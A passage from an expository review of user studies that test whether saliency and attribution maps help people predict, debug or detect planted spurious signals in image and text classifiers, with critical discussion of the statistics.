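The test set contained six correct detections, four missed animals and four false alarms. Someone who only said whether there was an animal in the picture would have predicted the network's answer correctly in six of the 14 cases, or 43%, which is worse than either group did. But someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right ten times, or 71%, which is better than 60.7%. Participants could have picked up this strategy from the examples, because the network had reported the animal in nine out of every twelve.

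Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. The researchers divided these into features a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features mentioned were ones a map could highlight, compared with 54.6% among people who did not. For horses, people who saw maps named the legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and the colour and background less often.

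The maps changed what people noticed but hardly improved their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that noticing a feature isn't enough, because a map doesn't show how much the network's score would drop if the feature were missing, or how the feature would look from another angle. The figures also fit their worry that maps lead people to neglect general attributes, but can't confirm it. They are shares of everything a person listed, so when one share rises, the other must fall. No one established that colour or contrast mattered to this network either, and if they didn't, it was sensible to neglect them.

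Participants also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. They correctly predicted its answer on 79.4% of the pictures where it had found the animal, but on only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. They seem to have made the assumption that Yang and colleagues observed, that the machine sees what they see. But the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors, so expecting better performance wasn't unreasonable. The 67.3% also combines people who saw maps with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that maps cause overconfidence.

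### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with three tasks instead of one. They recruited 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the screening, which included a practice round and a quiz on the instructions. Each person did one task under one condition, in three sessions. In each session, they saw five training pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. The training pictures stayed available during the test so that nobody had to rely on memory.

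Each task had eight conditions, with about 30 people in each. In six conditions, the training pictures came with attribution maps, each condition using a different method. In the seventh, the pictures had no maps. The eighth was a control in which people saw maps of what naturally catches the eye, computed without the model. If maps only made people pay more attention to the task, these maps should have helped too.

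In the first task, a network separated wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's overall shape, and the network seemed to rely on the veins or the edge. In the third, a standard ImageNet network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. The network was right on half of the pictures in the wolf and fox tasks. The researchers didn't balance the leaf task this way because they didn't expect ordinary people to know the plants.

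The study's measure, Utility, compares people who trained with maps to people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a new picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. In the wolf task, people who trained with Grad-CAM scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions, and people without maps scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average, 1.34, is the overall Utility of Grad-CAM on this task.

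| Maps during training | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

*\* Significantly better than training without maps.*

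Maps therefore helped people predict two of the three models. In the wolf task, Grad-CAM's advantage stayed at around 20 percentage points in every session. In the leaf task, people with plain gradient maps began 13 points ahead, but by the last session people without maps had cut that lead to 4 points, so the maps may mostly have made learning faster. The Utility values of the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because people without maps already scored 70% to 79% on the leaves, where even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33.

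The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the worst methods for wolves and among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the gradient breaks up a large region, such as a snowy background, into specks that are hard to interpret, but suits fine details such as leaf veins. Grad-CAM and occlusion are too coarse to pick out a vein but work well for a background.

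On the foxes, no method did better than training without maps. A modest benefit could go undetected in a group of 30, but five of the six values are below 1 and the other is exactly 1.

### Why maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible causes, one of which was that the maps for the fox network were less correct. They measured correctness with deletion, the usual removal test, and the maps did not score unusually badly on the foxes. In the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores, and two alternative metrics predicted Utility no better.

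This is good evidence against using such metrics to choose a method for people to use. It is weaker evidence that a map's correctness doesn't matter, because a deletion score depends on how the software removes the pixels, as it did with the breast-MRI classifier. Experiments with maps of known correctness can avoid this problem.

The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so being too complicated to read can't explain why they alone failed. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by measuring how well each map compressed as a JPEG file, since a simple picture takes up less space than an intricate one. Simpler maps were more useful in the wolf task, but the results in the leaf task were inconclusive.

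Colin and colleagues suspect that the highlighted regions of the two kinds of fox look too much alike, so the viewer still has to guess, as with the tiger cat. To test this, they cut out the patches that each method rated most important for each class and used LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates how similar two images look to people, to compare them. On their scale, higher scores mean greater similarity. The fox patches scored between 0.378 and 0.410, depending on the method, and the wolf and husky patches between 0.241 and 0.309. Across all methods and tasks, higher similarity went with lower Utility.

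Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but one of their results contradicts a strict threshold. In the leaf task, the patches from integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411, higher than any patches in the fox task, yet these maps significantly improved people's predictions.

The similarity score also depends on which part of the image a map highlights. In the wolf task, ranking the six methods by similarity reverses their ranking by Utility, apart from a tie for last place. But all six explained the same network, which used the same evidence. Because snow and grass look less alike than a wolf's face and a husky's, a low similarity score may simply mean that the method correctly highlighted the background, in which case the score partly measures correctness.

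Comparing the tasks doesn't settle the question either, because there are only three and they differ in more than similarity. The wolf network had a simple rule because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures. The fox pictures were selected from both the successes and failures of an ordinary network, whose errors may have had many unrelated causes. People without maps scored only 59% to 62% on the foxes, not far above the 50% they would have scored by giving the true labels. Perhaps nobody could have learned this network's behaviour from fifteen examples, even with information about what it responded to. A more direct test is to give people that information and see whether they improve. Researchers later tested the concept-based method CRAFT on the same three tasks.

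### Satisfaction, ability and metrics can favour different methods

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of judging a map. The 168 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three pictures with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted whether it would be right on each of six more pictures. They also rated their trust in the maps and the network and their satisfaction with the explanations. The researchers then scored the maps with seven mathematical metrics of correctness, simplicity, stability and overlap with the object.

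| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average error of the accuracy estimates | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to the best accuracy estimates. It also led to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but not significantly fewer than Guided Backpropagation. Yet Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the metrics, including deletion. Its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values.

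Grad-CAM's advantage is small and may come from how the maps looked. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint under LIME's maps and absent from Guided Backpropagation's. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but viewers still had to combine the two in their heads.

No group worked without maps, so the study can't show that any of the three methods helped. And if the network classified more than 63% of the test pictures correctly, as networks of this kind usually do on ImageNet, someone who always answered "right" would have beaten even the Grad-CAM group.

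### How strongly the results point to missing information

Colin and colleagues' results fit the prediction that maps help only when the rules a network might be using involve different places in the image. The wolf network relied on the background instead of the animal, and the leaf network on small parts that a beginner would otherwise overlook. For the foxes, the possible rules did not differ in location in this way. Alqaraawi and colleagues' study also fits, because its maps drew people's attention to particular parts of the animal but barely improved their predictions.

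Neither study shows that missing information was the cause. Nobody knew which features the fox network or the cat-and-horse network used, so nobody could check whether people had found the right place but misjudged what mattered there. The maps may also have been wrong, and the available metrics are too unreliable to rule this out. Shen and Huang's background errors, though few, suggest that missing information was not the cause.

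The evidence therefore shows more clearly when maps help than why they fail. Maps can help people predict the answers of a model that relies on something in an unexpected place. Missing information is a plausible reason for the failure on the foxes and has better support than complexity. But incorrect maps, or a model with no simple rule to learn, could produce the same results.

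## Experiments with maps built to be correct

An attribution map can fail because it misrepresents what drove the model, or because people can't use it even though it is correct. These failures are hard to tell apart in a trained network because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Colin and colleagues found a weak link between correctness metrics and usefulness, but the metrics are unreliable, so the finding doesn't show which failure is responsible. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what the correct map is and designing the task around it.

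### Peaks, valleys and shifted highlights

Baer and colleagues replaced the trained network with a rule they wrote. They showed 200 participants curves of 200 points. Each curve was a random walk (a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at every step) with a peak or valley 30 points wide added to it. An added peak made the curve class A and an added valley made it class B, and the simulated AI always classified the curve correctly. The random walk also has peaks and valleys of similar size, so it is hard to tell by eye which one was added.

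A coloured highlight marked the stretch that supposedly drove the AI's answer. For one group, the highlight sat on the added shape. For the other three, the researchers moved it left or right until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the shape. They also added noise and smoothed the result to imitate a real attribution method. Only the position of the highlight differed between groups.

Even a fully correct highlight shows only where the evidence is, not whether it is a peak or a valley. The position was random and unrelated to the class, so the highlights couldn't reveal the answer, and the researchers could show them during both practice and the test. Participants had to look at the curve under the highlight and learn which shape went with which class.

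This is easy for someone who knows the rule. They can compare the middle of the highlighted stretch with the average of its two ends. A peak raises the middle by 1, while the random walk shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of about

$$0.15\sqrt{30/4} \approx 0.41,$$

where 0.15 is the size of a typical step. If these shifts roughly follow a bell curve, the walk cancels out the peak less than 1% of the time. Baer and colleagues warn that some curves may be ambiguous even to someone who applies the rule perfectly, but by this estimate there were very few of them.

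| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of the highlights clearly affected people's scores. People with fully correct highlights scored about 15 points higher than those whose highlights were 70% correct and 17 points higher than those at 55%, and nobody in those two lower groups got more than 75% of the answers right. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain at 85%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference.

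Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which highlights stop being useful. That threshold may be specific to the way they degraded the maps. In the 55% group, the highlight had moved by almost half its width, which puts the tip of a symmetrical peak near the highlight's edge. The highlighted part was mostly a slope and some random movement, so a careful observer could reasonably have concluded that the AI responded to slopes. A real method might instead spread small errors over the whole curve and do less harm.

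But correct maps were not enough for many participants to predict the answers well. In the fully correct group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, a score someone guessing would reach about six times in a thousand. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. If incorrect maps were the only obstacle, this group should have scored close to 99%. Increasing overlap from 55% to 100% raised average accuracy by 16.5 points and left about 30 points to gain, so correcting the maps closed roughly a third of the gap in this task.

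Lack of effort or practice may explain some of the remaining gap. Participants worked online for a fixed £3, and half finished within about 12 minutes. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether the shifted highlights were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

### What the unsuccessful participants were missing

The experiment rules out two of the proposed causes of these failures. Nobody has expectations about which part of a random curve should matter, so participants can't have taken a sensible-looking map as confirmation. The AI always followed the true rule, so there was also no flaw to look for. The two remaining difficulties are working out which property of the highlighted stretch matters and getting from single examples to a general rule. The experiment can't separate them, because no group saw highlights labeled "peak" or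 "valley", or several examples side by side.

Here, the property the model used was visible, but viewers had to identify it themselves, and only some did. In the two-pixel models, the map and the picture together weren't enough to determine which property the model used.

Participants' scores did not always match their ability to describe the rule. Of the 14 people in the fully correct group who named the right pattern, 12 were high scorers, so people who could state the rule could usually apply it. But of the 23 high scorers, nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. These 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them scored 80% or more. The researchers counted even a brief mention of peaks as correct, so some people credited with naming the pattern may have understood little.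 A study that tested only predictions could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same participants than one that only asked for the rule.

Some people seem to have struggled with the highlights themselves. When asked what the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the coloured areas and did not mention the curve. They apparently took the map to be the whole explanation, when it only marked where to look.

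People can also misread the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of 150 review sentences at random and asked 50 online workers how important a given word had been to the model. The workers only had to read the answer from the intensity of the colour, but their ratings also depended on irrelevant features, such as the word's length and whether it was capitalised. Showing importance as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues point out that such misreadings can occur however faithful the explanation is.

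Participants were poor judges of whether they had understood the AI. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where average accuracy was barely above chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. Even with fully correct highlights, participants who scored below 80% gave ratings of their own understanding that were almost unrelated to their accuracy.

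### How far real maps fall short

The rival explanation could still account for many failures in practice if real maps are more like the 55% highlights than the 100% ones. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested real attribution methods on similar artificial curves. They trained two kinds of network on eight datasets and checked how well plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion picked out the region that distinguished the classes. On their scale, a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Of the 96 average scores they report, one for each combination of network, dataset, method and class, only 17 are above 0.5, and the highest is 0.75.

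These scores can't be converted into overlap percentages, and a low score isn't always an error. For example, when a curve jumps to a new level, a network may need only the jump, so a map that highlights only the jump would be correct. Still, real maps probably often miss much of the evidence. Users may then have two problems, and fixing only one would not be enough.

The same study helps explain why correctness metrics predict usefulness so poorly. The correlations between a map's overlap with the known region and its score on a removal test ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Correctness could therefore matter a great deal to users, as it did with the shifted highlights, and studies that measure it by removal could still miss the effect.

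### When the explanation is the model

Another way to guarantee correctness is to use a very simple model. A weighted sum is fully defined by its weights, so anyone who sees them sees exactly how the model works.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used a model that adds up a weight for each word to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and highlighted words according to their weights. These highlights show what the model responds to as well as where, because it responds to the words themselves. Participants could also edit the practice reviews and see how the model's answer changed. Yet those who saw the weights correctly predicted 54.5% of the model's answers, compared with 53.1% for those who did not.

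The weights did help with the narrower task of rewriting a review so that the model changed its answer. People succeeded on 36.7% of reviews when they could see the highlights, compared with 8.2% without them. On test reviews, where nobody had highlights, the group that had seen them earlier succeeded on 16.0% and the other group on 15.0%. People could use a map while they were looking at it, but they learned little from it that helped with the next review. They did lower the model's confidence slightly more than the other group, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

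This is good evidence for the fourth proposed reason, that people have trouble combining individual maps into a picture of the whole model. The maps were correct and identified the property, but the model had a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and each review showed only a few of those weights.

Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people change the answers that BERT, a neural network that processes text, gave on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues then trained a weighted sum to imitate BERT, highlighted words by its weights, and listed the 20 strongest words for each class. People who practised with these highlights and lists changed BERT's answer on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. The imitation agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of reviews, so a summary can be useful without being exact. But the highlights and lists didn't make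 people better at predicting BERT's answers.

The number of weights matters too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 998 people to predict a model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight, and its exact weights were either shown or hidden. People predicted its estimates best when they could see the weights of the two-feature model. When the researchers later looked for signs of information overload, they found that people who saw all eight weights did worst.

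Visible weights also made people less likely to correct estimates that were far too high for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. This fits the idea that users don't know which flaw to look for, since people could deal with the problem once they knew where to look.

Even an exact account of two models may not show people which is better. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models for pricing Airbnb rentals in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. When the models were weighted sums of two kinds, and the weights shown described them exactly, people chose correctly 50.9% and 54.2% of the time.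 With random weights, they did so 54.8% of the time, perhaps because some picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. With SHAP explanations, they did so 61.6% of the time, but only on a version of the data where even random weights led to 60.2% correct choices.

A person would have to know what drives rents in New York to recognise the New York model by its weights, as the theorem by Chen and colleagues implies.

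### A map designed to give away the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people benefit from a map that is certain to contain the information they need. The 42 participants all had some machine learning experience and did two tasks.

In the first experiment, participants chose between two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one properly and the other on mislabelled data, in which the "bus or train" pictures showed cars, vans and trucks, so the second network had become a car detector. After seeing 32 examples with both networks' answers, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures. They also answered three general questions about which network to deploy.

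In the second task, participants saw a picture, a single network's answer, and a copy of the picture with a large blurred rectangle. They had to predict whether the blur would change the network's answer.

Some participants had no maps, and others had SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either during practice only or throughout. The oracle maps followed simple rules that the researchers wrote. For the first task, if a network answered "bus or train", its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If it answered "no", its map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident network's map had the brighter highlight. A participant who worked out these rules could therefore always tell from the two maps which network was the better choice for that picture.

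The rules for making an oracle map don't depend on which pixels the network used, so the map isn't correct in the sense of showing what drove the output. The experiment therefore tests usability separately from correctness.

| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
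| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 63.1% ± 10.4 |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 54.2% ± 11.6 |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

*Accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.*

After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. This does not show that the maps had no effect. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a statistics guide for biologists, a non-significant result can also mean that the study was too small to find an effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then use the data to rule out anything larger. Baer and colleagues did this when they compared the 70% and 55% groups, and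 could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

Im and colleagues' data can't support a conclusion like this. In the first task, people with the oracle throughout scored 7.8 points higher than people without maps, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21, as large as Grad-CAM's benefit in the wolf and husky task. Even this range is probably too narrow, because each group had only five to seven people and the published intervals appear to treat every answer as independent, although one person's answers tend to be similar in quality. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have missed very small improvements, but the data don't rule out a large one.

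Comparing the oracle group with a perfect score is more informative. The six people who had the oracle throughout, all with relevant experience, averaged nearly four wrong answers out of 15 in the first task, although their maps settled 12 of the questions. The three general questions can't account for all of these errors, so the group did not fully extract the information in the maps. This supports the distinction between incorrect and unusable maps without relying on the non-significant result, though the group was very small.

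The oracle was a weaker aid in the blur task. It showed random highlights whenever the network had answered "no", but participants already knew the network's answer. Im and colleagues note that the oracle didn't always indicate the right answer in this task.

### Reading one map or looking for a pattern

Participants also described in writing how the networks behaved. The car detector's main flaw was that it mistook cars for buses and trains. Among people with oracle maps, 41.7% described this flaw, compared with 16.7% of people without maps and 12.5% of people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Given the group sizes, the first two figures are five people out of 12 and one out of six. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the oracle's favour about three times in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the oracle maps helped people notice the flaw.

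The participants interpreted the oracle's simple rules in very different ways. One worked out that if the first network's map highlighted a car, the second network was probably right. Another decided that the first network looked for smooth lines.

The blur task also had a simple pattern: if the network had answered "no" to the original picture, blurring never changed its answer. Five of the six people without maps (83.3%) mentioned this, compared with 33.3% of those with the oracle and three of the 24 (12.5%) with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A gap as large as the one between the first and last groups would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments, although this overstates the evidence if the researchers chose the pattern after reading the descriptions. The maps may have distracted people from something they could have learned from the answers alone. But people without maps were no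 better at predicting the effect of blur, so success at describing the network did not go with success at predicting it, as in Baer and colleagues' study.

The timing of the maps also seems to have affected how people worked. Of those who saw maps only during practice, 38.9% said they compared each new picture with similar examples. Of those who had maps throughout, only about 6% said this, and 16.7% described nothing but reading the map for each picture. Im and colleagues suggest that this habit, which is also common in professional work, may partly explain why the oracle helped less than they expected.

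If so, memory is only part of the reason people struggle to build up an understanding of the whole model. A map of the current image also encourages them to answer from that map alone, even when they could learn more from earlier examples. The SmoothGrad results in the first task fit this explanation, since people scored 80.0% with maps during practice only and 48.9% with maps throughout. The oracle results do not, because people did slightly better when they kept the maps.

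## Experiments with models that have a planted flaw

Planting a flaw in a network lets researchers check people's conclusions against a known answer. They add a signal to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and then test whether attribution maps reveal this reliance. They can also give only some users a hint about the signal, to test whether users fail because they don't know which flaw to look for.

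### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to check a network that detects knee arthritis on X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether explanations would help, the researchers trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. For each flawed network, they altered the training pictures of a single class by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

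A network may ignore a signal even if it predicts the label, so they measured each network's reliance with a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the signal added, $f$ gives the network's answer, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. If a network puts 100 clean hand X-rays into age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them into "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

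A high score shows that the tag can override everything else in the picture, but a network with a high score still needs the bones to tell the other four age groups apart.

### Comparing the maps of flawed and normal networks

Before testing people, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They made three comparisons:

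- The known-signal measure compares the flawed network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value means that the map points to the flaw.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed and normal networks' maps of the same clean picture. A high value means that someone who sees only clean pictures gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of the same picture with the signal added. A high value means that the normal network looks as guilty as the flawed one.

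A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the flawed network. For hand X-rays and the hospital tag, the average values were as follows.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
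| Normal network's map against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can point to a visible signal the user knows about, but do not reveal an unknown one. The cause-for-concern values hardly support the second claim. SmoothGrad's 0.39 is weak similarity by their own guide, so the flawed network's maps of clean pictures looked quite different from the normal network's. Only Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 randomisation tests, came close to high similarity.

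But a low similarity doesn't show that anyone would notice the flaw from the maps, either, because the engineer has only the flawed network's map and no normal one to compare it with. Two normal networks that start training from different random weights might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.39, in which case the difference would not be due to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured this, but they don't report the comparison, which makes 0.39 hard to interpret.

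The false alarms are more damaging. SmoothGrad's map for the flawed network had a similarity of 0.66 to the ideal map, but the map for a network that ignored the tag still reached 0.53. On the dog pictures, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' findings about watermarks. This supports the rival explanation, that the maps are wrong. However, a spurious score below 0.1 only rules out frequent changes of answer, so the tag may still have slightly changed the normal network's output scores.

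The maps failed on blur even though the signal was in the picture. SmoothGrad's known-signal value for the hand X-rays dropped to 0.20. Part of this drop may come from how the maps were scored, because the ideal map covers the whole background, while a network could detect blur from a few edges. But a viewer who saw those edges highlighted would still have to guess that their sharpness mattered.

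### Testing for a named concept

The user study included TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that works with named properties instead of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. You can use it to test, for example, whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
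2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, meaning the numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.
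5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the change is positive.

In symbols, if $a(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h$ for the function that turns them into the zebra score, then

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}.$$

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. The result is a global explanation, which covers a whole class and identifies what the network responds to. However, the concept's score ignores the size of each change, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly in every picture gets a perfect 1.

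TCAV also depends on someone proposing the right concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested directly for the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the flawed networks' reliance on them and raised fewer false alarms than the maps did. It failed to detect blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and other parts of the hand, the scores for flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

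Software can propose concepts by cutting pictures into segments and grouping similar segments. In a test of one such method, ACE, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Would people recommend the flawed network?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A randomly chosen group heard beforehand about possible spurious signals. Depending on the condition, participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or just the predictions.

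| | Normal network, no hint | Normal network, hint | Flawed network, no hint | Flawed network, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

*Median ratings. Asterisks mark the conditions that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.*

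SmoothGrad users gave the flawed network a median rating of 3 with or without the hint. Only people who had both the hint and TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. If map users had lacked only a hypothesis, the hint should have led them to reject the network too.

The maps did help somewhat. Without any hint, SmoothGrad users gave the flawed network a median rating of 3, while people who saw only predictions gave it a 4. SmoothGrad users gave the normal network a 4, so the maps made them warier of the flawed network specifically. That is more than the paper's title suggests, but it may still not be enough, because 3 is the middle of the scale and a hospital would want its engineer to reject the flawed network.

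TCAV's advantage is also less clear than it looks. The hint lowered the TCAV group's median rating by one point for both the flawed network and the normal one, so the gap between them was one point with or without the hint, as it was for SmoothGrad. The hint may have made TCAV users stricter without making them better at telling the networks apart. One-point differences deserve some caution, however, because medians on a five-point scale are crude, and people with a hint but no explanations rated the flawed network above the normal one. A rating also doesn't show whether the person had found the flaw.

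*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by three of the same authors, used a more conspicuous signal, placing all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network's median rating was 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Participants were more inclined to reject the network than in the later study, perhaps because a whole background is easier to notice than a tag. Some still recommended it, however, and participants rejected it less firmly than networks with other kinds of bug.

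### A choice between the picture and its caption

The TCAV paper contains a harsher test of whether it is enough to know which feature to suspect. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network, the caption was always the correct label. For the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network could learn from the object, the caption, or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the object.

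Fifty online workers then each did six tasks about a single network. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with either SmoothGrad or integrated-gradients maps, and rated on a ten-point scale how important the object and the caption had each been to the network. The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

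These workers knew both candidates, saw both in the pictures, and only had to compare two separate places. The result is therefore hard to explain by a missing hypothesis or by missing information about what the network used at each place. Incorrect maps are a better explanation. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not, although both described the same network. Letters also have sharp edges, which some attribution methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned.

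The maps in this task were harder to read than those of wolves in snow, because people had to weigh small, bright highlights on the text against fainter highlighting over a larger object. Even a correct map doesn't show how to add these up. The experiment also covered only two of the networks, and Kim and colleagues were promoting TCAV, an alternative to maps. They showed that TCAV scores tracked the right answer but didn't test whether people could use them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* lists the result as a risk of maps but still describes them as valuable for detecting bias.

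### Not knowing the signal and never seeing it

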